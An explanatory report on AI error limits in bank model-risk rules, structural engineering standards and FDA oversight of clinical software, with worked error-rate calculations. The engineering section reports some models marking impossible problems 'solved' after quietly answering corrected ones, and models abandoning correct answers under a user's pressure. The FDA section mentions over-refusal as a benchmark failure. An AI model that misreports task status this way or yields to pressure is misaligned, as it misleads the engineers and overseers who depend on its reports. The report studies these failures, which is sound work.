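The guidance defines a model as a complex quantitative method that uses statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into quantitative estimates. Spreadsheet arithmetic and software that follows fixed rules do not count as models. Footnote 3 also excludes generative AI, which includes language models, and agentic AI, because both are new and changing quickly. But it says a bank's own risk management should determine suitable controls for any system the guidance does not cover. The bank therefore still has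 to control its loan-document system, but the agencies have not described what adequate control would be.

The guidance does not cover the language model in that system or the fixed rules that check its output. It probably does cover any conventional statistical model the bank trains to rank figures by how doubtful they are, since it still applies to AI that is neither generative nor agentic. The figures may also be used in a credit model that the guidance covers. The agencies list poor inputs among the sources of model risk, so whoever validates the credit model has good reason to ask how many of its debt limits are wrong.

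In April the agencies also planned "in the near future" to ask the public for information on banks' use of AI (OCC, *Model Risk Management*, 2026). The request would impose no rules. It was still only a plan in June (CNA, *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*), and there is no sign that the agencies had issued it by the end of November. The FDIC has published a separate request, but it concerns examinations of banks' information technology (FedScoop, *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow*).

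### What examiners look at instead

On 4 November 2026 the OCC gave its examiners a framework for generative and agentic AI, which it announced in *Super Intelligence* (2026). US federal agencies now use the term "super intelligence" for AI. The law firm Mayer Brown, in *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"* (2026), calls it the first AI-specific framework from a federal bank regulator. The framework creates no new requirements and mostly lists things a bank "may" or "could" do.

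Under the framework, the strength of the controls depends less on technical sophistication than on the consequences of failure, the system's authority to act and the degree of human oversight. For example, a simple rules-based program that can start transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps draft internal documents (OCC, 2026). According to *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk*, a Legal 500 article (2026), the OCC's examples place real-time credit decisions in the highest of four risk tiers and AI-assisted underwriting in the second. A system that only copies figures for staff to use might belong in a lower tier, but that would be hard to justify for one that declared borrowers in breach of their loans.

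According to a summary by another law firm, Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), monitoring may cover both average performance and rare events that could do serious harm. If the bank reported only its overall error rate, it would miss these rare events, because debt limits are just 5% of its figures.

Before the OCC's framework existed, US regulators were already asking banks what limits they put on AI agents, whether they could audit the agents' decisions and how they would shut the agents down, according to a Reuters report based on unnamed sources and carried by Khaleej Times, *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026). The framework does not cover state-supervised banks, which are about 79% of US banks. Pape (2026) reports in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* that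 the state agencies' umbrella group has published its own examination questions and risk tiers.

### Applying the steps to the loan-document system

The bank can follow the validation steps even though the guidance excludes its language model. The tests and limits in this table are illustrative.

| Step | What the bank does | What counts as a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory | Records the supplier, the underlying model and version, the permitted documents and the person responsible | The supplier will not name the model |
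| Materiality | Rates debt limits high and filing references low | One rating covers all 200,000 figures |
| Conceptual soundness | Checks that the system receives every amendment along with the original agreement | The system reads each document on its own |
| Outcome analysis | Compares 2,400 random figures with the agreements in force | Any error, if the limit is 0.125% |
| Monitoring | Checks 200 random figures a month | Two or more errors in a month |

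Comparing interest rates with what borrowers actually pay also counts as outcome analysis. Planting errors tests the reviewers, so it gives evidence about the whole process rather than the model. A supplier's benchmark score is not outcome analysis for this bank, because the benchmark uses different documents and a different definition of an error.

Published tests on financial documents, such as the OCBC and Perfios studies described earlier, are mainly useful for choosing which methods to try. In both studies, companies tested their own methods, and neither study's results come close to the bank's limit.

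A bank's choice of which outcome to measure also matters. In July 2025 Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced 45 job cuts in customer service after introducing an AI voice bot. The bank said the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week, but the Finance Sector Union said calls were rising and the bank was offering staff overtime to cope. In August the bank reversed the cuts and apologised, accepting that its assessment had left out relevant considerations. The decision to cut the jobs would have been wrong even if the bot had handled every call it took correctly.

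The invented bank's current system would fail its outcome test, because at an error rate of 1%, a sample of 2,400 figures would contain about 24 errors. But the guidance doesn't stop the bank from setting its threshold at 1% and declaring success. Effective challenge is the main protection against this. A validator can ask for the calculation behind the threshold, which would show that 1% is far more than the bank can tolerate.

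The monthly check has to balance false alarms against slow detection. Suppose two or more errors in a sample of 200 raise an alarm. If the true error rate is 0.125%, this will happen about once every three years. If the rate rises to 1%, it will happen in about 60% of months, so the bank has a 93% chance of noticing within three months, by which time the system will have read 50,000 figures. For debt limits, where errors should be far rarer, a single confirmed error could be enough reason to stop using the system to read them.

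### Who may stop the system

The agencies recommend making individuals responsible for each stage and watching for conflicts of interest, but they do not specify who must be able to switch a model off. The head of lending would be a poor choice for sole control, because that person's targets may depend on how fast loans are processed. The bank could let either the validator or the operations manager suspend the system immediately, and require both to agree before it restarts.

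The power to stop the system is of little use if the bank cannot work without it. Reading every figure by hand would take 11 people working 1,500 hours a year each, while the present review needs only four or five. Unless the bank can find the other six or seven quickly, managers will be under pressure to keep a faulty system running. The bank might keep enough trained staff to read the debt limits by hand and leave less urgent figures until later.

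Once the system is stopped, the bank has to find the loans the error affected. As Legal 500 notes, the OCC suggests that banks identify everyone affected by an AI error, assess the harm to each and independently verify that they have put it right. If the system misread a standard clause, the bank has to find every other loan with that clause as well as correct the loan that revealed the problem. To do this, it needs a record of which version of the system read each agreement.

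### Where the steps fit a language model badly

Validators can examine a credit model's inputs and the weight of each, but a language model has no comparable list of reasons for choosing one interest rate over another. The agencies accept that comparing a model with others may be more practical than studying its theory. For the bank, conceptual soundness then depends mostly on which documents the surrounding system gives the model, which answers it withholds and what it does when a check fails.

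Bought models are harder still, because a supplier may withhold its code, data and methods. The agencies recognise this but still expect a bank to understand the model's design, development data and performance. The supplier may itself rent a language model from another company and know little about its training. PYMNTS's *OCC Brings Agentic AI Into Bank Examinations* reports a warning from the law firm Polsinelli that a supplier can also switch the underlying model under a contract signed before the bank was using AI. The firm recommends contract terms that require notice of material changes.

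A bank that cannot get such terms can watch for changes itself. It could run the same 500 figures through the system every week and count how many answers differ from the week before. It needs no answer key for this, only a record of how much the answers normally vary. A sudden jump in the count would suggest that something has changed, though the test would not detect a new version that answers differently only on other inputs.

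Because the model can change at any time, validation before first use goes out of date quickly. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) notes that the OCC believes validating a system only once may not be enough when its outputs vary or when model updates and new prompts change how it behaves. The bank could repeat the 2,400-figure test after every change of model or prompt, but with monthly updates this would take 2,400 hours a year, more than a third of the time the bank now spends on review.

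The inventory can also be misleading if it lists only product names. Three products from three suppliers may all use the same language model, so a weakness in that model would affect all three. The agencies ask banks to consider this kind of shared dependence.

### The UK, Singapore and the EU

The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority set out five principles in its supervisory statement SS1/23, which took effect in May 2024 for banks that use approved internal models to calculate their capital. The principles cover identifying and classifying models, governance, development and use, independent validation, and ways to reduce the remaining risk. They are much like the American ones, but SS1/23 defines a model more broadly. The definition includes methods with qualitative outputs, and the statement does not exclude generative AI, so a British bank would find it harder to argue that a language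 model falls outside the definition.

The guidelines that the Monetary Authority of Singapore put out for consultation in November 2025 go further. They explicitly cover generative AI and AI agents, and would apply to all financial institutions in proportion to their risks. Institutions would keep an inventory of their AI uses and rate each by its impact, complexity and how heavily they rely on it.

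The EU's AI Act classes systems that assess an individual's creditworthiness as high-risk, except those that detect fraud. High-risk systems must be appropriately accurate, among other requirements. A system that reads signed agreements with companies does not score individuals, but it could become high-risk if the bank started using it to help decide who gets a mortgage.

None of the three sets a maximum error rate, so a bank working in all of these places would still have to calculate its own.

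### Room to adapt, or a gap in oversight

Supporters of the American exclusion think detailed rules would soon be out of date, or would burden harmless uses. Campbell (2026), in *Bowman*, reports that Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, favours lighter regulation of low-risk AI. FINOS's *SR 11-7 Just Wrote Itself Out of the GenAI Conversation* (2026) treats the exclusion as a chance for the industry to comment before the agencies decide what to do, but this argument gets weaker the longer the promised request takes to appear. Harker (2026), in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, argues that examiners already have usable tools.

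Critics reply that the least understood models now have the least specific guidance. The American Banker opinion piece *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* objects that bankers must work out the controls for agentic AI themselves. It cites a 978% rise in US lawsuits related to generative AI between 2021 and 2025, but the starting number was probably very small, and the figure does not measure banks' losses. A second American Banker piece, *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, advises banks to build their controls around the risk, "not the footnote".

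The exclusion probably changes less than either side suggests. The guidance is unenforceable even for the models it covers, so including language models would not have obliged any bank to test them. But it would have given validators a text to cite when a business manager wanted to skip a test. The OCC's framework now partly serves that purpose at national banks.

Small banks have more reason to complain. Most have less than $30 billion in assets, so the guidance was not written mainly for them, and many are supervised by states and fall outside the OCC's framework. They are also likely to buy their AI from suppliers who have little reason to negotiate with them. A small bank needs as many test results as a large one to support the same claim, but has fewer people to check them.

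## Requirements in engineering

Bank supervisors let each bank choose its own error rate. Building codes set a target probability of failure, but the target applies to the structure, not the calculations behind it, so an engineering firm still has to work out how many wrong answers its load-checking AI assistant may give.

The rules depend on what the AI does. If it helps an engineer with a design or a calculation, a qualified person is responsible for the result, and somebody usually checks it. If it runs inside a product that could hurt people, such as a braking system or a flight computer, the manufacturer has to show that the product is safe.

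### How engineers check and sign a calculation

An engineer starts by writing down the loads, the building code that applies and the assumptions, such as how the ends of a beam are held. The engineer then works through the load cases, which are the combinations of weight, people, wind and snow that could act together, multiplies the loads by safety factors, and compares the forces in each part with its strength. A checker reviews the work, and a licensed or chartered engineer signs it and becomes responsible for it, whatever software did the arithmetic.

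EN 1990, the Eurocode on the basis of structural design, links the amount of checking to the harm a collapse would do. Its 2002 edition, which a newer one is gradually replacing, suggests values, but countries can set their own.

| Structure | Who checks the design | Reliability index over 50 years | Probability of failure in 50 years |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Farm buildings | The designer | 3.3 | 1 in 2,100 |
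| Homes and offices | Another person in the organisation | 3.8 | 1 in 14,000 |
| Grandstands and concert halls | A separate organisation | 4.3 | 1 in 120,000 |

By this scheme, an assistant that reviews its own calculation does no more than the check suggested for a farm building.

### What the reliability index means

The *reliability index*, $\beta$, is another way to write a probability of failure. If $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, then

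$$P_{\text{failure}} = \Phi(-\beta).$$

In the simplest case, a beam's strength and the load effect on it vary independently, and both follow normal distributions. If they have means $\mu_R$ and $\mu_S$ and standard deviations $\sigma_R$ and $\sigma_S$,

$$\beta = \frac{\mu_R-\mu_S}{\sqrt{\sigma_R^2+\sigma_S^2}}.$$

The index is therefore the number of standard deviations between the average safety margin and zero.

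These targets are for a calculated probability of failure, which allows for weak steel and heavy snow but not for human error. EN 1990 warns that real failures depend heavily on human error, so a firm can't treat the 1 in 14,000 target as an allowance for wrong calculations, whether a person or an AI system makes them.

### What recent tests found

Leading models now solve most examination-style problems. *EngTrace* (Gull, Safder and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models on 150 problem templates from five branches of engineering, using 15 versions of each template with different numbers. The best model scored 98.8%, but it solved all 15 versions for only 90% of the templates. The weakest scored 81% and solved all 15 versions for 31% of the templates. A firm that tested each type of calculation with only one set of numbers would miss many of the types that a model gets right only some of the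 time.

Experts read 137 of the wrong answers and attributed most of them to calculation errors. By contrast, *Toward Engineering AGI* (2025), an earlier study of open-ended design tasks, reports that pure computation errors were rare, at 9% or less. The difference may come from the tasks. An exam question supplies the loads and supports, whereas a designer has to choose them and can make many mistakes before calculating anything.

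Errors that stop the software are easy to notice. In *Automating Structural Analysis Across Multiple Software Platforms Using Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-5.2 failed every problem when it wrote input for two commercial programs, SAP2000 and ETABS. It often used a slightly wrong name for the table that defines the load patterns, so SAP2000 could not import the file. An error is more dangerous when the program still runs. According to *Large Language Models and their Awareness of Mechanics and Spatial Geometry* (2026), the eight best open-weight models failed to produce a working simulation on 9.9% of tasks. On another 17.1%, the simulation ran but contained a physical error that was hard to detect.

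With building codes, models can make a different kind of error, citing a clause that is irrelevant or does not exist. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Benchmark for Fire Safety Code Interpretation*, tested 12 models on Hong Kong's fire safety code. The best model answered 90% of the 400 multiple-choice questions correctly. Registered architects and fire engineers marked written answers from a smaller group of models, whose average accuracy scores were about 57 to 65 out of 100. An answer with invented content still earned 30 points, so these scores are not error rates. The researchers dropped 32 of the 100 written questions because the markers disagreed too much about them, which may have removed some of the hardest questions. Claude Opus's multiple-choice score fell from 86% to 81% when the prompt did not mention Hong Kong.

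A model can also point out a flaw in a problem and still mark it solved. In *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem*, Yang and Wang (2026) gave 14 models 30 pairs of mechanics problems. Each pair had one valid problem and one made physically impossible by a single change, such as a load beyond the point of collapse. Three recent Anthropic models failed to reject 12 of their 90 impossible problems. In 11 of those cases, the model pointed out the flaw, answered a corrected problem and marked the original "solved". Software that read only the status would miss the objection, though an engineer who read the whole reply would see it.

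Yang and Wang found that the reply format greatly affected the results. When they replaced the option "cannot solve" with "flawed" and asked for the defect, Claude Opus 4.8 rejected all 30 impossible problems, up from nine, but solved only 19 valid ones, down from 24. A firm that changes its reply format therefore has to retest how well the model rejects impossible problems and how well it solves valid ones.

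Models may also reject a correct calculation when an engineer doubts it. *TrussTutor-Bench* (Apostolakis, Jahedazad and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 200 problems about trusses, which are frameworks of straight bars. The models solved between 64.5% and 97% of the problems. It then showed each model a correct solution with a message from a student who insisted it was wrong. Each model rejected between 1.6% and 50% of the correct solutions to problems it had solved itself. The test included no neutral question for comparison, so some models may be too critical even when nobody objects. All 13 found at least 90% of planted errors, but each solution contained at most one error, nearly always in the first or second step.

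### Who accepts the design

Changing what approved the answer had the largest effect in these tests. *Vibe Building* (Jiang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) had language models propose building designs while a physics program calculated whether each design met the seismic and wind limits. When a language model replaced the program as judge, it approved 49% of the designs, but only 21% complied, and 58% of its approvals were wrong. A stronger judge was wrong in 57% of its approvals.

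The judge saw the design and the limits but no calculated forces, so this tests judgment without calculation. A physics program is not enough on its own either. In the main experiment, between 77% and 91% of designs met the basic limits, depending on the language model, but only 24% to 36% also passed further earthquake and wind simulations and a check that the beams had buildable proportions.

Older work supports the same division of labour. *A Large Language Model-Empowered Agent for Reliable and Robust Structural Analysis* (2025) found that a Llama model understood structural mechanics in general terms but was too unreliable when it answered directly, and did much better when it wrote code for an ordinary program to run. But code that runs can still describe the wrong structure. In *A Lightweight Large Language Model-Based Multi-Agent System for 2D Frame Structural Analysis* (2025), 88.5%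 of a Gemini model's scripts ran without an error message, yet the model often failed to describe a sound frame.

### A unit error in the load calculation

Suppose an 8-metre beam, supported at each end, carries a floor, with a machine at the beam's midpoint. The firm multiplies every load by a safety factor of 1.5, which makes the floor load 15 kilonewtons (kN) per metre. The machine's data sheet gives its mass as 6,000 kg. The assistant treats this as 6,000 newtons, or 6 kN, but the machine weighs 6,000 × 9.81 newtons, or 58.9 kN. The beam can resist a bending moment, the turning effect that bends it, of 200 kilonewton-metres (kNm). These figures are invented.

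| | Assistant | Independent recalculation |
|---|---:|---:|
| Weight of the machine | 6 kN | 58.9 kN |
| Moment from the floor (15 × 8² / 8) | 120 kNm | 120 kNm |
| Moment from the machine (1.5 × weight × 8 / 4) | 18 kNm | 177 kNm |
| Total | 138 kNm | 297 kNm |
| Share of the beam's capacity | 69% | 148% |

The 69% looks plausible, and every multiplication is correct. The recalculation reveals the error only because it starts from the data sheet. A second program given the assistant's 6 kN would also produce 69%.

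A rough check of the total load would also catch the error. Without the safety factor, the floor weighs 80 kN and a six-tonne machine about 60 kN, so the supports should carry around 140 kN, but the assistant's figures give 86 kN. The firm could also use software that stores a unit with every number and reports an error when kilograms are added to newtons, but this would not help if the assistant had already mislabelled the machine's mass as "6,000 N".

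The beam might stand for years. In normal use the moment would be about 198 kNm, just within its capacity, so the error has used up nearly all of the safety factor. Suppose the beam's real strength averages 250 kNm with a standard deviation of 20, and the largest moment in 50 years averages 198 kNm with a standard deviation of 30. Then

$$\beta = \frac{250-198}{\sqrt{20^2+30^2}} \approx 1.4,$$

which means about a 7% chance of failure, roughly a thousand times the target for an office building.

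The firm can use this to set its error limit. If one beam in 1,000 left the office with an undetected error this bad, those errors would add an average risk of about 1 in 14,000 per beam, as much as the whole target. To keep the added risk to a tenth of the target, the firm could allow only one such beam in 10,000. By the rule of three, it would need 30,000 test beams without a dangerous miss to support a claim that it meets this limit. An ordinary program can supply the correct answers for the test beams.

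The firm should test that program too. *Verification-driven closed-loop multi-agent large language model framework for code-compliant structural design* (2026) describes a structural design system whose developers compared its calculation engine with textbook solutions and independent software on ten standard cases. The results differed by less than 1% for simple beams and by no more than 2% to 3% for more complex structures.

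Unit errors of this size occur in practice. *False Summit and Silent Drift* (2026) reports that Claude, while helping to build a chemical simulation, entered the molar mass of carbon as 12 kg per mole instead of 0.012, which made part of the calculation wrong by a factor of about 1,000. In the same study, a GPT model set a gas velocity at 14.6 metres per second instead of 3.45, and the mistake went unnoticed for 13 prompts. Benchmark scores can hide such errors. *TPS-CalcBench* (2026), a test of heat-shield calculations for very fast aircraft, scores the number and the unit separately, so a model can get full marks for a number with the wrong unit. Anyone using such a test to choose a model should look at both scores.

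### What professional bodies tell engineers

The American Society of Civil Engineers adopted a policy in 2024 stating that AI cannot be held accountable and cannot replace a professional engineer's training, experience and judgement.

The ethics board of the US National Society of Professional Engineers applied the same principle to a case that year. An engineer had used AI-assisted software to produce design documents and had given them only a cursory review. The client found misaligned dimensions and missing safety features. The board found that the engineer had acted unethically by failing to keep "responsible charge" of the design, which means real control over it and not just a signature at the end. It did not object to the use of the software.

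Neither body gives an acceptable error rate or a minimum amount of checking. Their advice establishes who is to blame for the overloaded beam, but a firm still needs the recalculation to prevent the overload.

### Why learned systems fit safety standards badly

Software safety standards rely on a specification of what the program should do. Under DO-178C, aviation's main software standard, developers are expected to trace each requirement to the code that implements it and to the tests that confirm it. If a requirement is "warn the pilot below 500 feet", a reviewer can find the lines of code that compare the altitude with 500.

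Developers train a neural network on examples, and the training adjusts millions or billions of numbers called weights. Most weights affect many different outputs, so a reviewer can't point to the ones that make the network recognise a runway.

Test coverage also becomes uninformative for neural networks. Testers of ordinary software measure how much of the code their tests have run, because an untested branch may hide a fault. But a typical image-recognition network performs almost the same sequence of multiplications and additions on every picture, so one photograph of a clear runway can run nearly all of the code without showing how the network handles fog.

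Critical systems must also be repeatable. Rabanser and colleagues note that flight-critical software must behave deterministically and that a reactor's protection system must respond identically each time conditions call for a shutdown. A small network with fixed weights can meet that requirement on suitable hardware, but a language model rented over the internet may not. In Yang and Wang's tests, Claude Opus 5 rejected 23, 26 and 29 of the 30 impossible problems in three early runs but only 12 in a later one, although the prompts and the reported model name had not changed. Yang and Wang could not tell whether the provider had altered the model or whether its results varied more than the first three runs suggested.

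### Standards written for AI

IEC 61508, the industrial safety standard, advises against using AI to correct faults at its three highest safety levels. Newer documents address when AI could be acceptable.

| Document | Field | Status |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | All industries | Published January 2024, with no binding requirements |
| ISO/IEC TS 22440 | All industries | In development, with comments on a draft of Part 3 closing in April 2026 |
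| ISO/PAS 8800 | Road vehicles | Published December 2024 |
| EASA's proposed AI rules | European aviation | Opened for consultation in November 2025 |
| SAE ARP6983 | Aircraft and air traffic equipment | Still a draft in 2025 |

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (TR 5469, 2024) covers AI that performs a safety function, conventional safety functions that guard equipment controlled by AI, and AI that helps people design safety functions. It sorts AI technology into three classes. Developers can assess Class I technology under existing safety standards, but they need extra methods to show that Class II technology has the necessary properties. Nobody yet knows a sufficient set of methods for Class III. A large language model that made safety decisions on its own would probably belong in Class III.

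TS 22440 is meant to turn this into something a manufacturer can follow, with separate parts for requirements, guidance and examples. For the guidance part, the *New Work Item Proposal* from the national standards body BSI describes the same uses of AI as TR 5469. ISO/IEC closed comments on the committee draft of the examples part on 11 April 2026. Until the requirements are final, a supplier's claim to "comply with TR 5469" means very little, because a technical report contains no requirements.

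ISO/PAS 8800 extends the existing safety standards for cars to AI. Developers can't trace a requirement to individual weights, so they apply many of the requirements to the data instead. They have to specify what the training and test data must contain, such as pedestrians at night or partly hidden signs, and then show that the data meets the specification. They also have to argue that the remaining errors are acceptable and watch for new ones after the car goes on sale.

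The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) grades AI by how much authority it has. Level 1 assists a person, Level 2 works with a person as part of a team, and Level 3 acts much more independently. The rules it proposed in 2025 cover only Levels 1 and 2. SAE, an American engineering standards body, and its European counterpart EUROCAE are writing ARP6983, which will give manufacturers a process for developing machine learning for aircraft. It concentrates on models that finish learning before they enter service.

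Nuclear regulators have given more general guidance. In September 2024 the Canadian, British and American regulators published joint principles for AI in nuclear applications. They advised developers to build on established nuclear safety practice and to design the wider system to limit the consequences if the AI fails. They did not ban AI or set a failure rate.

### Advice only, or certified for a narrow job

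The argument for keeping AI in an advisory role is that nobody can yet show that a large model is reliable enough to act alone. Littlewood and Strigini argued that testing cannot establish a failure rate as low as one in a billion flight hours, and learned systems also lack the traceable design that supports a conventional safety claim. If the model only advises, someone else may catch its mistakes.

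That protection works only if the person has the time and information to disagree. If a fabricator starts cutting steel as soon as the load assistant marks a beam "solved", the assistant's output is the final decision, whatever the firm calls it. A pilot with three seconds to respond to a warning also has little chance to question it.

The alternative is to certify AI for a narrow function with limits that a conventional system can enforce. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) calls for graded certification like that in aviation and the car industry. It cites ISO 21448, a standard for driving functions, under which developers define the conditions a system can handle, detect when it has left them and switch it to a safe fallback.

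One of the best examples is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. Its advice originally came from a table of about two gigabytes. Stanford researchers replaced the table with 45 small neural networks that took up less than three megabytes, and later proved mathematically that the networks had certain safety properties. The proof was possible because each network had only five inputs, such as the distance and speed of the other aircraft, and the table gave the correct advice. A language model that reads building codes has far more inputs, and there is no table of correct answers for it.

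Where such a proof is impossible, a simple monitor may be enough. A factory could let AI choose the speed of a robot arm while a conventional sensor cuts the power if a person comes too close. The safety claim then depends mostly on the sensor. This works when an ordinary sensor can detect the danger and the machine has a safe state. An aircraft in flight cannot stop as a robot arm can, and no sensor on a finished building will detect that somebody entered the weight of a machine in the wrong unit.

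## Requirements in medicine

No US regulator has set a maximum error rate for a hospital's AI dose assistant. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates clinical software that US law classifies as a medical device. Hospitals largely have to judge other clinical software for themselves.

### When clinical software counts as a device

In 2016 Congress excluded some software that supports clinical decisions from the definition of a device, as the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains. National Law Review's *FDA Clinical Decision Support Software Guidance Refresh* (2026) lists the four conditions the software has to meet:

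- It does not analyse medical images, signals from diagnostic tests or patterns from monitoring equipment.
- It works from ordinary medical information, such as a diagnosis, a single laboratory result or a published guideline.
- It supports a health professional's judgement instead of issuing commands.
- It lets the professional independently review the basis of each recommendation.

The dose assistant could meet all four conditions if a nurse types in the patient's weight and latest kidney result, and the assistant shows the manufacturer's dosing instructions beside its answer. It would fail the first condition if it adjusted insulin doses using a stream of glucose readings, because the FDA treats repeated measurements as a pattern. The exclusion covers only advice to professionals. The same assistant offered to patients would generally be a device, according to the training provider CITI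 Program.

The FDA revised its reading of these conditions in January 2026. It now says it will not enforce device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, provided only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. One of its examples is software that recommends a specific antibiotic based on the patient's history. The change matters for dosing, because often only one dose is suitable and a list of alternatives would be artificial.

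The FDA also removed most of the wording under which software for time-critical decisions automatically counted as a device, although National Law Review found one passage that still suggests it does. The FDA will instead consider urgency and how much the software automates when it judges whether a clinician can really review the advice.

The exclusion therefore depends heavily on that clinician. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) quotes the statute, which requires that the software be *intended* to enable independent review, so that the clinician does not rely primarily on its recommendation. None of the four conditions requires anyone to measure how many wrong recommendations clinicians catch. The experiment with Greek teachers suggests that being able to check an answer is not enough. A hospital that buys an assistant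 outside device regulation should plant some wrong dose recommendations and measure how many its clinicians catch.

### The FDA's two questions about risk

On 18 August 2026 the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a 30-page discussion paper. It is neither draft nor final guidance. It states that it sets no expectations for companies' applications and does not address whether the FDA has the legal power to do what the paper discusses.

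The FDA proposes to place each device function on a grid. One axis shows what the software does, and the other shows how serious the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong output. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) describes four positions on the first axis. Software can give information without directing anyone to act, give information that directs action, act under a clinician's supervision, or act alone.

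Risk depends on how serious the consequences could be as well as on how independently the software acts. Software that prescribes antibiotics on its own for a confirmed strep throat ranks below software that starts clot-dissolving treatment on its own for a stroke. Software that only gives advice can also rank high. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) reports that the FDA puts advice on hydrocortisone for poison ivy low on the grid and advice on adjusting long-acting insulin high.

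Companies can't lower a function's position by rewording its answers. An answer that is specific and personal enough directs action, even if it leaves out the word "should" or adds "talk to your doctor" (Hall Render, *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight*, 2026). A conversation may begin with a patient asking what a drug does and end with instructions to double the dose, so the FDA is considering whole conversations as well as single replies.

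### An exam, then supervised practice

Doctors can't be tested on every patient they might meet, so they sit exams and then work under supervision. The FDA is considering a similar approach for generative AI. Companies would test the finished product, including its prompts, documents and safeguards, not just the language model inside it.

The exam stage, which the FDA calls benchmarking, has ten possible elements, though not every device would need them all. According to Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies through FDA review, one element covers doses based on weight or kidney function, unit conversions and implausible values. Another covers repeated runs and reworded questions. A third tests whether the device stays within its intended scope, and refusing too much also counts as a failure.

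*Clinical confirmation* follows, and the FDA describes five ways to do it, in order of increasing rigour:

1. Run the device on information from past patients.
2. Run it alongside live care but hide its answers from staff, which is called shadow deployment.
3. Test it with actors who play patients.
4. Have clinicians judge its output on real cases.
5. Run a prospective clinical study, which may be a randomised trial.

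The FDA has not settled what a device should be compared with. Digital Health Insights' *FDA floats “board exam” model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026) quotes two options, a panel of qualified clinicians or "a median clinician in practice". When a clinician uses the device, the comparison might instead involve the two working together. The median clinician is a weak standard for rare, severe errors, as the average clerk was for the bank's debt limits.

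Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, argues that the two stages are essentially verification and validation under new names. Lenz's more serious criticism is that the FDA does not discuss how developers should derive the criteria a device has to meet. For the hospital, that would mean explaining where its limit of one dangerous answer in 10,000 came from. Without such a limit, there is no way to decide whether a benchmark score is good enough.

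### Trading evidence before approval for monitoring after it

The FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before approval if the company monitored the device closely afterwards. The company might repeat the benchmark, have independent clinicians review samples of real answers, and watch for declining performance.

Innolitics, which has lobbied for this trade since 2024, argues that a study before approval tests one version on one group of patients, while monitoring can detect problems nobody predicted. That is true, particularly when a supplier changes the underlying model. But monitoring finds rare errors slowly, and patients are exposed to them in the meantime.

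Suppose the hospital's staff ask 50,000 dose questions a year and a pharmacist reviews 200 random answers a month (both numbers are invented). If one answer in 1,000 is dangerous, ten times the hospital's limit, the chance that a month's sample contains a dangerous answer is

$$1-(1-0.001)^{200} \approx 18\%.$$

Finding the first dangerous answer would take five or six months on average, and by then the assistant would have given more than 20. Showing that the rate is within the limit would take 30,000 reviews with no dangerous answers, or more than 12 years. Monitoring is much better at detecting a sudden rise in common errors, so it can justify accepting some uncertainty about those, but it is a poor substitute for testing where a single error could kill.

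Lenz notes that the FDA has offered this kind of trade before and, in practice, has been reluctant to make it.

### Responses since the consultation closed

The comment period closed on 19 October. RAPS's *GenAI* counts more than 500 comments, with widely varying advice. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports the two axes but wants objective criteria for placing a device on them, because two companies could otherwise place similar products differently. It also asks the FDA not to assume that a tool is riskier just because patients use it. This request seems right for a tool that prepares questions for a future appointment, but not for one that tells a patient how much insulin to take tonight.

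Opinions on monitoring also differ. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that monitoring standards are still too loose and that suppliers don't always ensure their products keep working well. MedTech Dive reported that the industry group AdvaMed, in an earlier consultation, opposed universal monitoring requirements and warned against duplicating existing quality rules.

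Formal FDA policy may be months or years away, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). Congress could also act through a draft Senate bill that would specify which AI health products the FDA oversees and let the agency evaluate software changes on a rolling basis, according to ExecutiveGov's *Senate Draft Bill Seeks Inputs on Healthcare AI Oversight*.

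There are few precedents for medical devices that use generative AI. The US health department told MedTech Dive that the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component but none that used generative AI. Innolitics counts one exception, an UpDoc product that the FDA cleared in December 2025. The disagreement may be about definitions, since Innolitics describes the product as a conversation wrapped around a fixed protocol. A dose assistant could use the same design, with a language model to interpret the question and an ordinary program to calculate the dose.

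### The EU and the UK

European law gives less weight to a clinician's ability to review the advice. Under Rule 11 of the EU's Medical Device Regulation, software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is at least a class IIa device, so an independent body has to assess it. The class rises if a wrong decision could cause serious harm or death. The dose assistant, used in the same way, could therefore be exempt in the US and need independent assessment in the EU.

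Britain still uses older rules that let companies place some clinical software in the lowest class and certify it themselves. The regulator has said it wants to move more software into higher classes, and it is testing ways of assessing AI devices through a programme called AI Airlock. NHS standards separately require the manufacturer and the hospital to keep a record of hazards and show how they control them.

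None of these systems sets a maximum rate of wrong doses.

### What medical benchmarks count

OpenAI released HealthBench in May 2025. It contains 5,000 health conversations, and 262 doctors wrote the criteria for judging the replies. Each criterion carries positive points for something a good reply should include, or negative points for something harmful. For one reply,

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{points for all criteria the reply meets}}{\text{maximum possible positive points}}.$$

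OpenAI's o3 scored 60% at the time, and GPT-4o scored 32%. On a harder subset of 1,000 conversations, o3 scored 32%, and GPT-5 scored 46% three months later.

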